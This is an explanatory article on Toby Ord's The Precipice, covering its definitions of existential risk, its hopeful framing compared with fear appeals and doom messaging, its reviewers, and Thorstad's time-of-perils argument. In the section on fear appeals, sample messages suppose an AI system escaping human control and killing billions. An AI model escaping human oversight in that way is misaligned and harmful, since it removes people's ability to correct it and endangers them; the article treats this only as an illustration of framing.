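# Hopeful framing of existential risk: The Precipice compared with fear appeals and doom messaging about AI

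## The Precipice and the study of risk messages

Hopeful framing of existential risk presents threats to humanity's survival alongside a good future and people's power to reach it. A well-known example is *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself, and he estimated the chance of an irreversible catastrophe this century at about one in six, but he told readers that the book was not pessimistic. Others who warn about the same dangers, especially artificial intelligence, lead with the likelihood of disaster. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested for decades how frightening and hopeful messages affect people, mostly on more everyday subjects than human extinction.

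### The book and its readers

The book came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Before turning to existential risk, Ord worked on global health and poverty, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to try to do the most good. He is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

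Ord considered writing *The Precipice* as an academic book. In MacAskill and Ord's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), two years before the book was published, he explained that he had settled on "the really serious end of general non-fiction" because it would reach more people. He hoped that people already worried about existential risk would give the book to friends and family, and he planned to give it to people in government himself.

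Ord put the technical material in endnotes and appendices, which by his own count make up 49% of the book. He described this as a trick for writing two books in one. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books estimated some 250 pages of text and another 200 or so of notes and appendices. In the introduction, Ord wrote that he had been "ruthless" in cutting jargon, needless detail and the defensive qualifications of academic prose from the main text. This makes the book readable, but readers who skip the notes get a less hedged account.

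Ord also thought the usual case for caring about existential risk put people off. That case starts from a figure such as 10<sup>53</sup> future people and concludes that even a tiny chance of saving them matters enormously. He told MacAskill that this made the concern look "unnecessarily nerdy", and that even people who like mathematics suspect a trick in it. His own parents had marched against nuclear weapons, so he saw no reason ordinary people could not worry about the loss of humanity's whole future.

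Ord was also careful with the good news. When Wiblin and colleagues remarked that the hopeful last chapter was rather conservative, he answered that stories of a radically transformed humanity repel many readers, who then assume that the whole argument depends on such stories. These were his judgements about his audience, and he did not present them as findings from any test.

### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

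The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, asked Ord for a one-sentence definition to use with newcomers. In the institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he defined existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and existential risk as the chance that this will happen. "Potential" here means the set of futures still open to humanity, valued by the best that people could realistically reach.

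Ord sorted these catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity gets stuck in:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans. An engineered virus that killed everyone would do it.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. Survivors might fall back to life before agriculture and never manage to rebuild.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing but locked into a terrible form. Ord's example in 2018 was a Nazi Reich that lasted a thousand years and then perhaps a million.

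Ord was not sure that the Nazis could have held on to power for so long with the technology they had, but thought a later regime might. In an essay for the website Edge, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), he imagined a government that forces surveillance into every room and uses AI to detect suspicious behaviour, which gives it enough time to develop still stronger tools of control.

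Unlike ordinary disasters, however large, all of these are permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but European civilisation did not collapse, so it does not meet the definition. A lasting tyranny qualifies as soon as escape becomes impossible, even if the regime survives for thousands of years afterwards. Ord excludes a case that many people would want to include, in which humanity drifts along a poor path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so. He calls that a failure to achieve our potential.

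The definition assumes that a good future is possible. A speaker can explain why extinction is bad by counting the dead, but to explain why a stable dictatorship belongs in the same class, they have to describe what people would otherwise have done.

### Where the hopeful language came from

Ord took his central story from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked in the 1980s on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Sagan wrote that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a line that Ord quotes with approval. The first chapter of *The Precipice* opens with another passage from Sagan, in which civilisations on many planets discover science and gain the means to wreck their worlds. Some set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. "Time of perils" has since become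 the name of the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall greatly if humanity survives the next few centuries. Ord calls the same period the Precipice.

Sagan leaves room for hope because he attributes the danger to a shortage of wisdom, which people might correct. On this view, nobody has to give up technology, and Ord thinks humanity could not have a long future without it. Ord also learned from Sagan's style, and in the Edge essay he credits Sagan with showing that a scientist can write beautifully for a popular audience and still get every sentence exactly right.

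The vocabulary came from another Oxford philosopher, Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most of the rest of the paper describes ways this could happen, including nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom suspected that scholars had neglected the subject partly because they found it depressing. He wrote that the point was to look soberly at what could go wrong and improve the chances of survival, "not to wallow in gloom and doom".

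Any hope in Bostrom's definition comes from the word "potential", which for him meant a fairly specific future. One of his four classes of disaster, "crunches", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres describe its first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and its second as an outgrowth of longtermism, an ethical view centred on the value of the very long-run future. Ord kept Bostrom's word but defined it more loosely, inviting readers to imagine a good future in terms of whatever they already cared about, such as art, justice or adventure.

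After Bostrom's paper and before *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tried to give hope a technical meaning in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They worried about a case that Bostrom's definition handles badly, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If that is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event people should try hardest to prevent. But if it is one, and humanity later escapes, then the "permanent" loss was not permanent.

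They responded by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. Before the takeover, humanity has an 80% chance of the free future, so the expected value is 80. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it cuts that chance to 5% and the expected value to 5. If the last escape route then closes, the expected value falls from 5 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

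If the rebels then win, the expected value climbs from 5 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such a jump an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggested that the origin of life may have been one. "Existential hope" is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The term began as a name for a probability of great gain, not for a mood or a style of speaking. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asks how useful the concept is likely to be in practice.

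It fits awkwardly with the definition in *The Precipice*. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that potential, in the book's sense, "only ever gets smaller", because it covers everything humanity could ever do. By that definition, no lucky event can add to it. The book's hope is therefore that people may manage to protect something of enormous value that they already have.

### What a frame is

A frame is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which shapes how an audience understands it. Researchers use the word loosely. Druckman (2001) observed that "frame" had spread through so many fields that it tends to lack a precise and consistent definition. *Framing social policy preferences*, a later review of research on attitudes to social policy, found that some studies call a treatment "framing" while others call a very similar one "priming" or "information".

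Equivalence framing describes the same fact in different words. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* recounts the classic example, the "Asian disease" experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People were much more likely to choose a programme against an epidemic when the description gave the number of survivors than when it gave the matching number of deaths. Ord's estimate could be reframed in the same way, since a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century is also a five-in-six chance of getting through the century without one.

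Such rewording can change what people feel. In *Affective components in promoting physical activity*, a randomised trial of messages about exercise, participants found messages about gains more hopeful and calming than messages about losses, which they found scarier. This result concerns emotion, and most people know roughly what is at stake with exercise.

Emphasis framing changes which facts the audience hears. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage* distinguishes emphasis frames, which vary what a speaker communicates, from equivalence frames, which vary how the speaker communicates it. Two talks on pandemics could both be accurate and still teach their audiences different things if one covered laboratory leaks and death tolls and the other covered faster vaccines and the prospect of a world without infectious disease.

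Nearly all of the contrast between *The Precipice* and gloomier messages is of this second kind, which complicates any experiment on it. If the second pandemic talk wins more support for public spending, the cause may be hope, or the audience may just have been glad to hear about the vaccines.

A frame is also separate from the speaker's own optimism. Ord writes of his "deep optimism about humanity's future" and thinks that humanity will probably survive this period. Those beliefs could be wrong. A speaker can choose a hopeful or frightening frame whatever they privately think of humanity's chances. Ord's optimism also increases what he thinks is at stake. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would not be so concerned about losing the future if all the trends pointed towards a dreary one of little value.

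### Fear appeals, hope appeals and doom messaging

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people to act by describing a threat and the harm it will do if they don't. A fear appeal about AI might read, "An AI system that escapes human control could kill billions of people, so tell your senator to vote for safety testing before somebody builds one."

A hope appeal tries to persuade by describing a good outcome and a possible way to reach it: "If companies test AI systems properly before release, those systems could help us cure diseases that have always killed people, and your senator can vote for that testing this spring."

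Doom messaging is communication whose main claim is that catastrophe is likely or nearly certain if nothing changes, for example, "The companies are racing to build an AI that nobody can control, and when they succeed we will almost certainly all die."

The first two sentences are appeals for the same vote. The third contains no call for action, but a speaker could add one by saying that only a worldwide ban will save us. Doom messaging and fear appeals can therefore overlap, since doom messaging is defined by a claim about probability and a fear appeal by a threat tied to a call for action. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for a separate matter, whether the audience believes that the action would work and that people can carry it out.

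Real messages mix these types. *The Precipice* describes nuclear close calls and gives a frightening number, but it also describes a vast and happy future, so "hopeful" fits the book on balance, though not every page.

### Ways to judge a message

People who ask whether a message "works" may have any of five outcomes in mind:

- Attention: whether people notice the message, read it or pass it on, and whether the issue rises among the problems they think important.
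- Risk perception: how likely and how severe they judge the danger to be.
- Policy support: whether they favour a particular measure, such as a testing law or an arms treaty.
- Action: whether they do something that costs them time or money, such as writing to a politician, donating or changing career.
- Accurate belief: whether their picture of the danger fits the evidence.

The last is the hardest to score, since there are no past human extinctions to check an estimate against. Ord concedes that his figures cannot be precise, but he gives them because readers could take "a grave risk" to mean anything from 1% to 99%. Even without a correct answer, a researcher can compare what listeners believe after a speech with what the speaker believes. If a speaker who puts the risk from AI at 20% leaves an audience convinced that it is 90%, the speaker has raised their perception of risk but also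 misinformed them.

The launch of *The Precipice* shows how a message can attract attention and raise fear without bringing readers closer to the author's view. Wiblin and colleagues report that an extract about diseases like COVID-19 was the most-read article on the Guardian's American site that day. The extract succeeded in getting attention, obviously helped by the news. But Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in 30 for an engineered pandemic. A reader who concluded that a virus like the one in the headlines might wipe out humanity would have paid attention and felt more afraid, but would have moved further from Ord's view.

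## How the book tells its story of danger and promise

Readers who turned from the Guardian's extract to the book met the promise before the danger. Ord's introduction begins, "If all goes well, human history is just beginning." In the rest of the first paragraph, he says humanity could have hundreds of millions of years on Earth, long enough to end disease and poverty, and perhaps trillions more among the stars. In the second, he says humanity is close to destroying itself.

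The first danger Ord describes in detail is a real event from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Its crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had broken out. The temperature on board was at least 45°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, whose consent he needed, agreed. On any of the three other submarines in the group, the two men's agreement would have been enough to launch. But B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

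Ord concludes that humanity has been lucky and cannot count on luck forever. He also argues that people can deal with the greatest risks because those risks come from human actions, and he warns that defeatism could bring about what it predicts. The submarine story supports his point about luck better than his point about control, because Arkhipov chose well but was on board by chance.

Much of what Ord says about the size of the risk could serve as the first half of a fear appeal. He puts the chance that the missile crisis would have turned into nuclear war at between 10% and 50%, though he warns that this is not the chance that humanity would have ended. He estimates the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the whole twentieth century at about one in a hundred. He puts this century's risk at one in six, which he compares to Russian roulette, and expects the risk to keep rising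 if humanity's power continues to grow faster than its wisdom.

The one-in-six figure already allows for some success. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he would put the figure at about one in three. He halved it because he expects people to respond as the dangers become harder to ignore. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, where people will probably remove one and could remove both.

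### The three stages

Ord's "grand strategy" for humanity has three stages. The first is to reach existential security, which he defines in chapter 7 as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum). Safeguards would keep the risk from rising again.

Ord divides the work of this stage into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means getting out of immediate danger by working on the most pressing risks and making near-term changes to norms and institutions. A treaty that reduces today's nuclear arsenals would help with this. Protecting it means setting up lasting safeguards that make failure almost impossible. One such safeguard would be a permanent institution that checked every powerful new technology before anyone could use it to cause a catastrophe.

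The words "stays low" matter because small risks add up. If humanity faced a one-in-six risk every century, it would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Even if the risk were one in a thousand per century, the chance of lasting a million years would be less than one in 20,000. To last, humanity needs the risk to keep shrinking. If the risk began at one in six and halved every century, humanity would have about a 70% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Lucas Perry, who interviewed Ord for the Future of Life Institute, described existential security as a place where the risk decreases every century.

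The second stage is the long reflection, a period after humanity reaches existential security in which it works out what future to aim for before making choices it cannot undo. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, that it could last for centuries. People would have to decide, for example, how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should keep some shared qualities or change in different directions. They might also need a constitution to stop separate civilisations from going to war.

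Ord imagines a public conversation during those centuries that people could join if they wished. He does not expect everyone to spend the time doing philosophy. He wants the conversation to reach conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later, but if some disagreements about values turn out to be permanent, he would settle for the best compromise available.

The third stage is to achieve humanity's potential by carrying out whatever the reflection recommends. Ord deliberately says little about this stage. His last chapter shows how much humanity could do, but he does not say which future it should choose.

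### Why safety comes first

Ord explained the order to Wiblin and colleagues by comparing humanity's situation to a fire. A well-coordinated humanity would put out the fires and fit alarms and sprinklers. It would then work out how best to use its resources before starting to use them.

Any plan for the future depends on avoiding existential catastrophes, because they are permanent by definition. Reflection has to come before the third stage because people may not be able to reverse steps such as settling distant galaxies or redesigning the human body.

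Ord calls existential security "the task of our time" and adds, "The rest can wait." Future generations can think about the ideal world at least as well as we can, but by then it will be too late to prevent a catastrophe in the twenty-first century. The philosopher Theron Pummer quotes the passage in his review of the book and replies that some of the philosophy cannot wait.

Waiting does reduce humanity's potential, because the universe is expanding and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a reflection lasting 10,000 years would lose two millionths of humanity's potential, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about 50 million years of delay.

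The order also helps Ord persuade people who disagree about the ideal future. A devout Catholic and someone who wants to re-engineer the human body may never agree on where humanity should end up, but both can want to prevent an engineered pandemic. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not want to spend all his conversations with critics defending a remark about the perfect world that his case did not depend on.

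### The ledge and the teenager

The book's title comes from an image of human history as a journey through the wilderness. Ord writes that in the mid-twentieth century humanity came through a high mountain pass and found that the only way forward was "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice". Nobody knows how likely we are to fall, but the ground opens out on the far side.

Ord told Fitch that the precipice is a dangerous stretch of the route that humanity has to cross, not a cliff edge it can step back from. Stepping back would mean giving up advanced technology, and without it an asteroid or some other natural disaster would eventually wipe us out. Humanity can't stay where it is either, because it would not survive many centuries of such high risk. Ord has also advised people who share his worries not to spend their energy arguing against technological progress.

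He does not use the image consistently. In the introduction he says that through our choices "we can pull back from the precipice", and later he writes of how long humanity has left to pull back from the brink. A reader who remembers those lines could reasonably think he wants humanity to retreat.

In his other main comparison, Ord likens humanity to a teenager. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old. If a million years were an 80-year life, humanity would be 16, which he describes as "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". In the introduction, he considers trillions of years and places humanity in its earliest infancy instead. If a trillion years were an 80-year life, we would be about eight minutes old.

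Comparing humanity to a teenager suits Ord's purposes better than comparing it to an infant, because an infant is helpless, whereas a teenager can choose whether to drive recklessly. People also expect teenagers to grow out of their recklessness, which makes the danger seem like a stage that humanity will pass through. But teenagers usually have adults to restrain them, and Ord points out that humanity has nobody in that role. He gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

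### Humanity as a single person

Ord often takes what he calls the "perspective of humanity" in the book, as when he compares humanity to a teenager. He asks what humanity should do, counting every generation that has lived or might live, whereas people usually ask what they or their country should do. He told the Future of Life Institute that this is no stranger than asking whether a trade deal is in America's interest.

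If humanity is like a person, it can have virtues and vices, and Ord calls the good ones "civilisational virtues". He thinks humanity is badly short of patience, prudence and wisdom. It rarely looks further ahead than a couple of elections, or about eight years. For the teenager, he said, this would be like risking a whole life for the sake of the next eight hours. (On the book's own scale it is nearer six.)

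Talking about humanity as a single player makes the problem look easier than it is. A single player could develop technology more carefully, and Ord doubts that the game would be very hard. But if one country holds back, another may run ahead. Ord admitted to Wiblin and colleagues that divisions between people often matter, and that nobody should take the perspective of humanity all the time. He uses it because he thinks people have neglected it.

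### Progress so far and the size of the future

Before describing the future, Ord tries to convince readers that the past went well. Before the Industrial Revolution, 19 out of 20 people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with one in ten when he was writing. Literacy rose from one person in ten to more than eight in ten, and life expectancy more than doubled, to 72 years. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book in the magazine Root Quarterly, Ord (2020) says that many of the harshest injustices against other people are behind us, but that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go and billions of animals suffer in the modern meat industry.

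Ord admits that it is easy to pick facts from history to tell a simple story of improvement. For centuries after people took up farming, they generally worked harder, ate worse and suffered more disease. But he thinks the long trend is clear enough that pessimists should have to explain why it would stop now. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who complained in 1830 that every generation believes it has seen its best days.

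A sceptic could make Macaulay's complaint about Ord, since people have often predicted the end of the world too. Ord answers that humanity gained the power to end the world only in 1945, with the first atomic bomb. But that answer also weakens the comfort he takes from history, because humanity has had that power for less than a century.

Ord describes humanity's potential by its duration, its scale and its quality:

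- Duration: the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and some stars will burn for trillions.
- Scale: the Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars. Ord calculates that travellers who could cross just six light years at a time could reach almost all of them.
- Quality: people could end malaria, dementia and torture. Ord calls a world without agony and injustice "just a lower bound on how good life could be", and asks readers to think of the best moments of their own lives as a hint of what might become ordinary.

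He told Wiblin and colleagues that these three measures show the size of the canvas on which humanity could paint a masterpiece. He compared the exercise to standing on the hills of Rome when it was a village and trying to imagine how far its influence would reach.

### How Ord chose his arguments

The Precipice imagines the future on an enormous scale, but its scenes are rather traditional. In one of them, the ageing Sun grows too hot for life on Earth, and humans carry the biosphere to another planet. Ord feared that stranger futures would repel readers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had chosen scenes like this as lower bounds on what humanity could achieve with technology not far beyond what it already has. Readers could recognise the result as a good continuation of human life, with better art, closer friendships and fewer early deaths.

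Ord tells readers that people need not create an alien world unless they want one. He could have described the future he privately thought most likely after 20 years of studying the subject, but he doubted that readers would follow him and worried that those new to the idea would think, "Well, who cares about that future". When Perry of the Future of Life Institute asked whether our distant descendants would still be human, Ord said perhaps not, but only if people choose to change, and future generations can make that choice.

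Ord also avoided the argument he had called nerdy, which justifies a project by its tiny chance of saving a vast number of people. Suppose the future could hold 10<sup>30</sup> people, and a project has a one in 10<sup>24</sup> chance of saving them. The expected number of lives saved is a million, so the project seems better than one that would certainly save a thousand people today. Ord said this had always felt to him like a proof that zero equals one, where you can't find the mistake but still don't believe it. He added that people from the humanities find it alarming that anyone would make moral decisions this way.

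Ord's high estimate of the risk makes that argument less necessary. If the chance of catastrophe is one in six, a government does not need astronomical numbers to see that it should act. An individual might still need them, because one person's donation or career may change the odds by less than one in a billion. Pummer raises this fair objection in his review of Ord.

In place of one clever argument, Ord offers five independent reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe:

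- Present people: in almost any realistic case, a catastrophe would cut short the lives of people alive at the time and destroy everything they cared about.
- The future: it would prevent everything that later generations could have been and done. This reason moves Ord the most.
- The past: earlier generations built the world we live in. We cannot repay the dead, but we can pass on what they left us. If we failed, we would be the first of 10,000 generations to do so.
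- Virtue: a species that gambles with its whole future is reckless in much the same way as a person who does so.
- Cosmic significance: Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life.

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that readers need to accept only one of these reasons. The first reason doesn't require a wonderful future, so someone who finds talk of other galaxies silly can still accept it. Pummer thinks the reasons cover fewer moral views than they seem to. Some philosophers hold that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones, and on that view a peaceful extinction might even be welcome.

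Ord wanted all of this to sound like common sense. In his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, he criticised the older habit of telling people they were wrong to care about saving lives and should work on computer programs instead. He said that this gets attention at first, but that he would rather make arguments that seem "naturally and deeply true".

### Why optimism makes the danger urgent

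Fitch asked Ord about the book's phrase "In optimism lies urgency". Ord answered that people often ask how he copes with such a depressing subject, but that the work gives him a profound sense of optimism because it lets him see how much humanity could still become. In his essay for Edge, Ord says this vision of the future inspires him to think more carefully about the risks.

Ord sees no conflict between believing in progress and worrying about extinction, because the better the future we could reach, the more we lose by not reaching it. A safety measure that would cut existential risk by one percentage point is worth one percent of that future's value. If the future's value rises from 10 to 1,000, the measure's value rises from 0.1 to 10.

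Optimism about our chances of survival, by contrast, may lead readers to decide that other people have the matter in hand. Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk invites that reaction because he assumes that many people will act. He suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that perhaps the headline number should be one in three, which is roughly the difference in risk between ignoring the dangers and doing everything possible about them.

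The argument depends on three beliefs: that the future could be superb, that we could easily lose it, and that what we do makes a large difference. Ord holds all three, but his readers may not. Psychologists have tested whether describing a good future changes how people judge extinction.

### What Ord asks people to do

At the end of the book, Ord lists his recommendations for policy and research. Most call for more research, especially on the worst versions of each threat, such as extreme climate change. His policy proposals include renewing New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which was then about to lapse, and requiring every company that makes DNA to order to check whether customers are trying to build a dangerous pathogen. He also wants laboratories with the highest level of biosecurity to be more open about accidents. Foot-and-mouth virus had leaked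 from one in Britain through a faulty pipe, and it leaked again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back.

These steps are small compared with settling a galaxy. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he wanted the book to last, and that he was cautious because it is easy to propose harmful policies and because people who diagnose a big problem well often spend far less time on the solution.

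In the interview, Ord also suggested what individuals could do. Biologists could work on the risk of engineered pandemics, and people in computer science could work on aligning advanced AI with human values. Others could donate, or start talking about the subject with family and colleagues. In the book, he tells those who could play a part that protecting humanity is "among the most noble purposes you could pursue", though he does not ask readers to drop everything else they hold dear.

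### How reviewers received the tone

Reviewing *The Precipice* for the Spectator in *How close is humanity to destroying itself*, the journalist Tom Chivers (2020) wrote that it was "not a gloomy book". He found the final section "moving and poetic". Ord's hope for the future was infectious, he thought, and so was his "horrified wonder" at how close humanity has come to ending it. Chivers was less impressed by the solutions, which he called woolly at times, and he could not tell exactly how Ord's calls for prudence and caution would turn into global action.

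The environmental journalist John Gibbons, reviewing Ord for the Irish Times, found the book too hopeful. He called its thesis "relentlessly upbeat" and some of its conclusions "earnest wishful thinking and techno-optimism". He objected most to its treatment of climate change. Ord accepts that the world could warm by as much as 13°C by 2300, which Gibbons thought would virtually wipe out agriculture, yet concludes that the known climate and ecological threats would not cause extinction or irrevocable collapse. Gibbons may have mistaken a narrow definition of existential risk for cheerfulness, since Ord does call such warming a tragedy. But if a reviewer can read that passage as reassuring, other readers probably can too.

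The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Defending the far future*, a review for the Australian Book Review, praised the book's "ringing" tone and called it a "clarion call" that he hoped people would heed. He was less impressed by its more fanciful ideas, such as the suggestion that rival schools of philosophy could settle their disputes by colonising different galaxies. He also thought Ord was too timid about AI. Ord calls it a grave danger but asks only that people proceed with caution, because a few rogue actors could defeat any ban. Sparrow replied that rogue actors could defeat regulation just as easily, whenever it got in the way of profit or national interest.

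## Whether the promised security and reflection are credible

Chivers could not see how Ord's calls for prudence would turn into global action. The same doubt applies to the whole plan. Ord tells readers that humanity can make itself safe for good and then take its time deciding what to do. If either step is impossible, the book gives them false hope.

### Why the risk has to keep falling

Humanity's chance of surviving several centuries is the product of its chances of surviving each one. That is why a constant one-in-six risk leaves only a 16% chance, or (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, of lasting ten centuries. If the risk halves every century instead, the chance of lasting indefinitely is

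5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × 47/48 × …

which settles at about 70%. Most of the danger comes early. Humanity would have a 72% chance of getting through the first four centuries, and after that a 98% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

If the risk falls more slowly, humanity may still not survive. Suppose it falls from one in six to one in seven the next century, then to one in eight, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × … × (n + 4)/(n + 5), which simplifies to 5/(n + 5). That is one in three after ten centuries and about one in 200 after a thousand. It approaches zero, so humanity would be certain to fail eventually, even though each century would be safer than the last. Ord therefore needs people to become much better at managing danger, and fairly soon.

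### What the happy ending adds to the case for urgency

The philosopher David Thorstad argued that reducing existential risk is often no more important when the risk is higher, although it seems obvious that it would be. He made this argument first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in an article, *High risk, low reward* (2023). He began with a simple model that Ord had used.

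Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The present century is then worth v(1 − r) on average, the next v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on forever. These terms add up to v(1 − r)/r. If r is one in six, the whole future is worth 5v, the value of five centuries of human life.

If people remove all of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries, the present century is worth v for certain, and humanity then faces the same future as before, worth 5v. The total is 6v, so removing the risk has added only v. The gain would be the same for any other constant risk. At one in 100, for example, the future is worth 99v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 100v. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future being saved is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

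The result is very different if the risk is about to fall. Suppose it is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century. By the same formula, the future after this century is worth 9,999v. If humanity survives this century, it gets that future plus the present century, for a total of 10,000v. The chance of survival is five in six, so the expected value is about 8,333v. Removing this century's risk raises that to the full 10,000v, a gain of about 1,667v.

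Both calculations use the same level of risk for this century and the same action to reduce it. They differ only in the forecast for later centuries, and the optimistic forecast makes that action more than 1,600 times as valuable. The optimism in Ord's phrase "In optimism lies urgency" is therefore a premise of his argument as well as its tone. A reader who accepts his one-in-six estimate but doesn't believe in the secure future he forecasts loses most of the reason to treat existential risk as far more important than everything else.

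Ord had noticed this problem. He told Wiblin and colleagues that on the simple model, work on existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that his allies usually argue for working on the risk because it is high, and that "there's something perhaps going wrong there". His solution was to add to the model the possibility that this is an unusually risky time.

Thorstad looked for other ways to restore the enormous value and found that most of them fail when the risk is high. Each century might be better than the last because more people will live, and live well. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. People might also make every future century safer by founding institutions that never collapse. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every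 century would be worth about half of v, and cutting it by nine tenths would be worth 45v.

That leaves the time of perils, and it has to be short. Thorstad calculated what it would be worth to cut this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. The results are in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
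|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

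Ord expects the dangerous period to last a handful of centuries, which is short enough for his argument. If the risk were one in six per century for five centuries and one in 10,000 per century afterwards, removing all of this century's risk would still be worth about 800v, where v is the value of one century.

Thorstad's result concerns how much the work of reducing existential risk is worth, not who will do it or how well. The headline of a summary from his university, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), could wrongly suggest that cheerful people are better at preventing disasters.

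Thorstad's objection still leaves reasons to reduce existential risk. Even on the simple model, removing this century's risk is worth a century of human life, and Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today. The objection does not affect Ord's first reason for acting, that a catastrophe would kill present people. But it may undermine the claim that tiny reductions in risk do more good than all other good works. On the simple model, a one-in-a-trillion reduction is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

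### Whether the risk will fall

Ord thinks the dangerous period has to end, either because humanity suffers a catastrophe or because it brings the risk down. This is a good reason to think the period will be short, but not that it will end well.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers in Wiblin and colleagues, asked Ord why risk, which has so far risen along with human power, would start to fall. Ord answered that the moral case for protecting the future is strong and that few people have heard it yet. In the twentieth century, animal welfare and environmentalism went from the margins of morality to its centre within about a generation. He said that within ten years of the environmental movement's start, nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister.

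Koehler said these examples made her more worried, because strong incentives were making factory farming and climate change worse even though more people cared about them every year. Ord replied that Britain had kept improving its standards for farm animals and had almost stopped burning coal. He guessed that the share of vegetarians was rising, but Koehler said it had been "oddly flat". Wiblin suggested that people talk about climate change because it is the environmental problem they have struggled with most, and that they have been fixing many of the others.

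Ord eventually said that his examples get him "halfway to the argument". They show that a new concern can become part of ordinary morality in a generation, but not that it will then win against people's other interests. Existential risk may also be a harder case than either example, because anyone can see a polluted river, and a bad flood can make voters angry enough to demand change. Ord told Fitch that people usually learn from disasters, and that with existential risks they will have to find the political will without one.

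Ord has some hope that better institutions would help. People today can found global organisations, which nobody could have done five hundred years ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic. He suggested to Fitch that countries could reserve seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for people who would speak for future generations, with some way of holding them to account.

Thorstad doubts that reforms like these could do nearly enough. In the example above, the risk has to fall from one in six to one in 10,000, a more than 1,600-fold reduction. He points out that the growing power of technology, the usual reason for thinking the risk is high, is also a reason to expect it to rise. Anyone who expects it to fall instead has to explain why, and he considers three attempts to do so.

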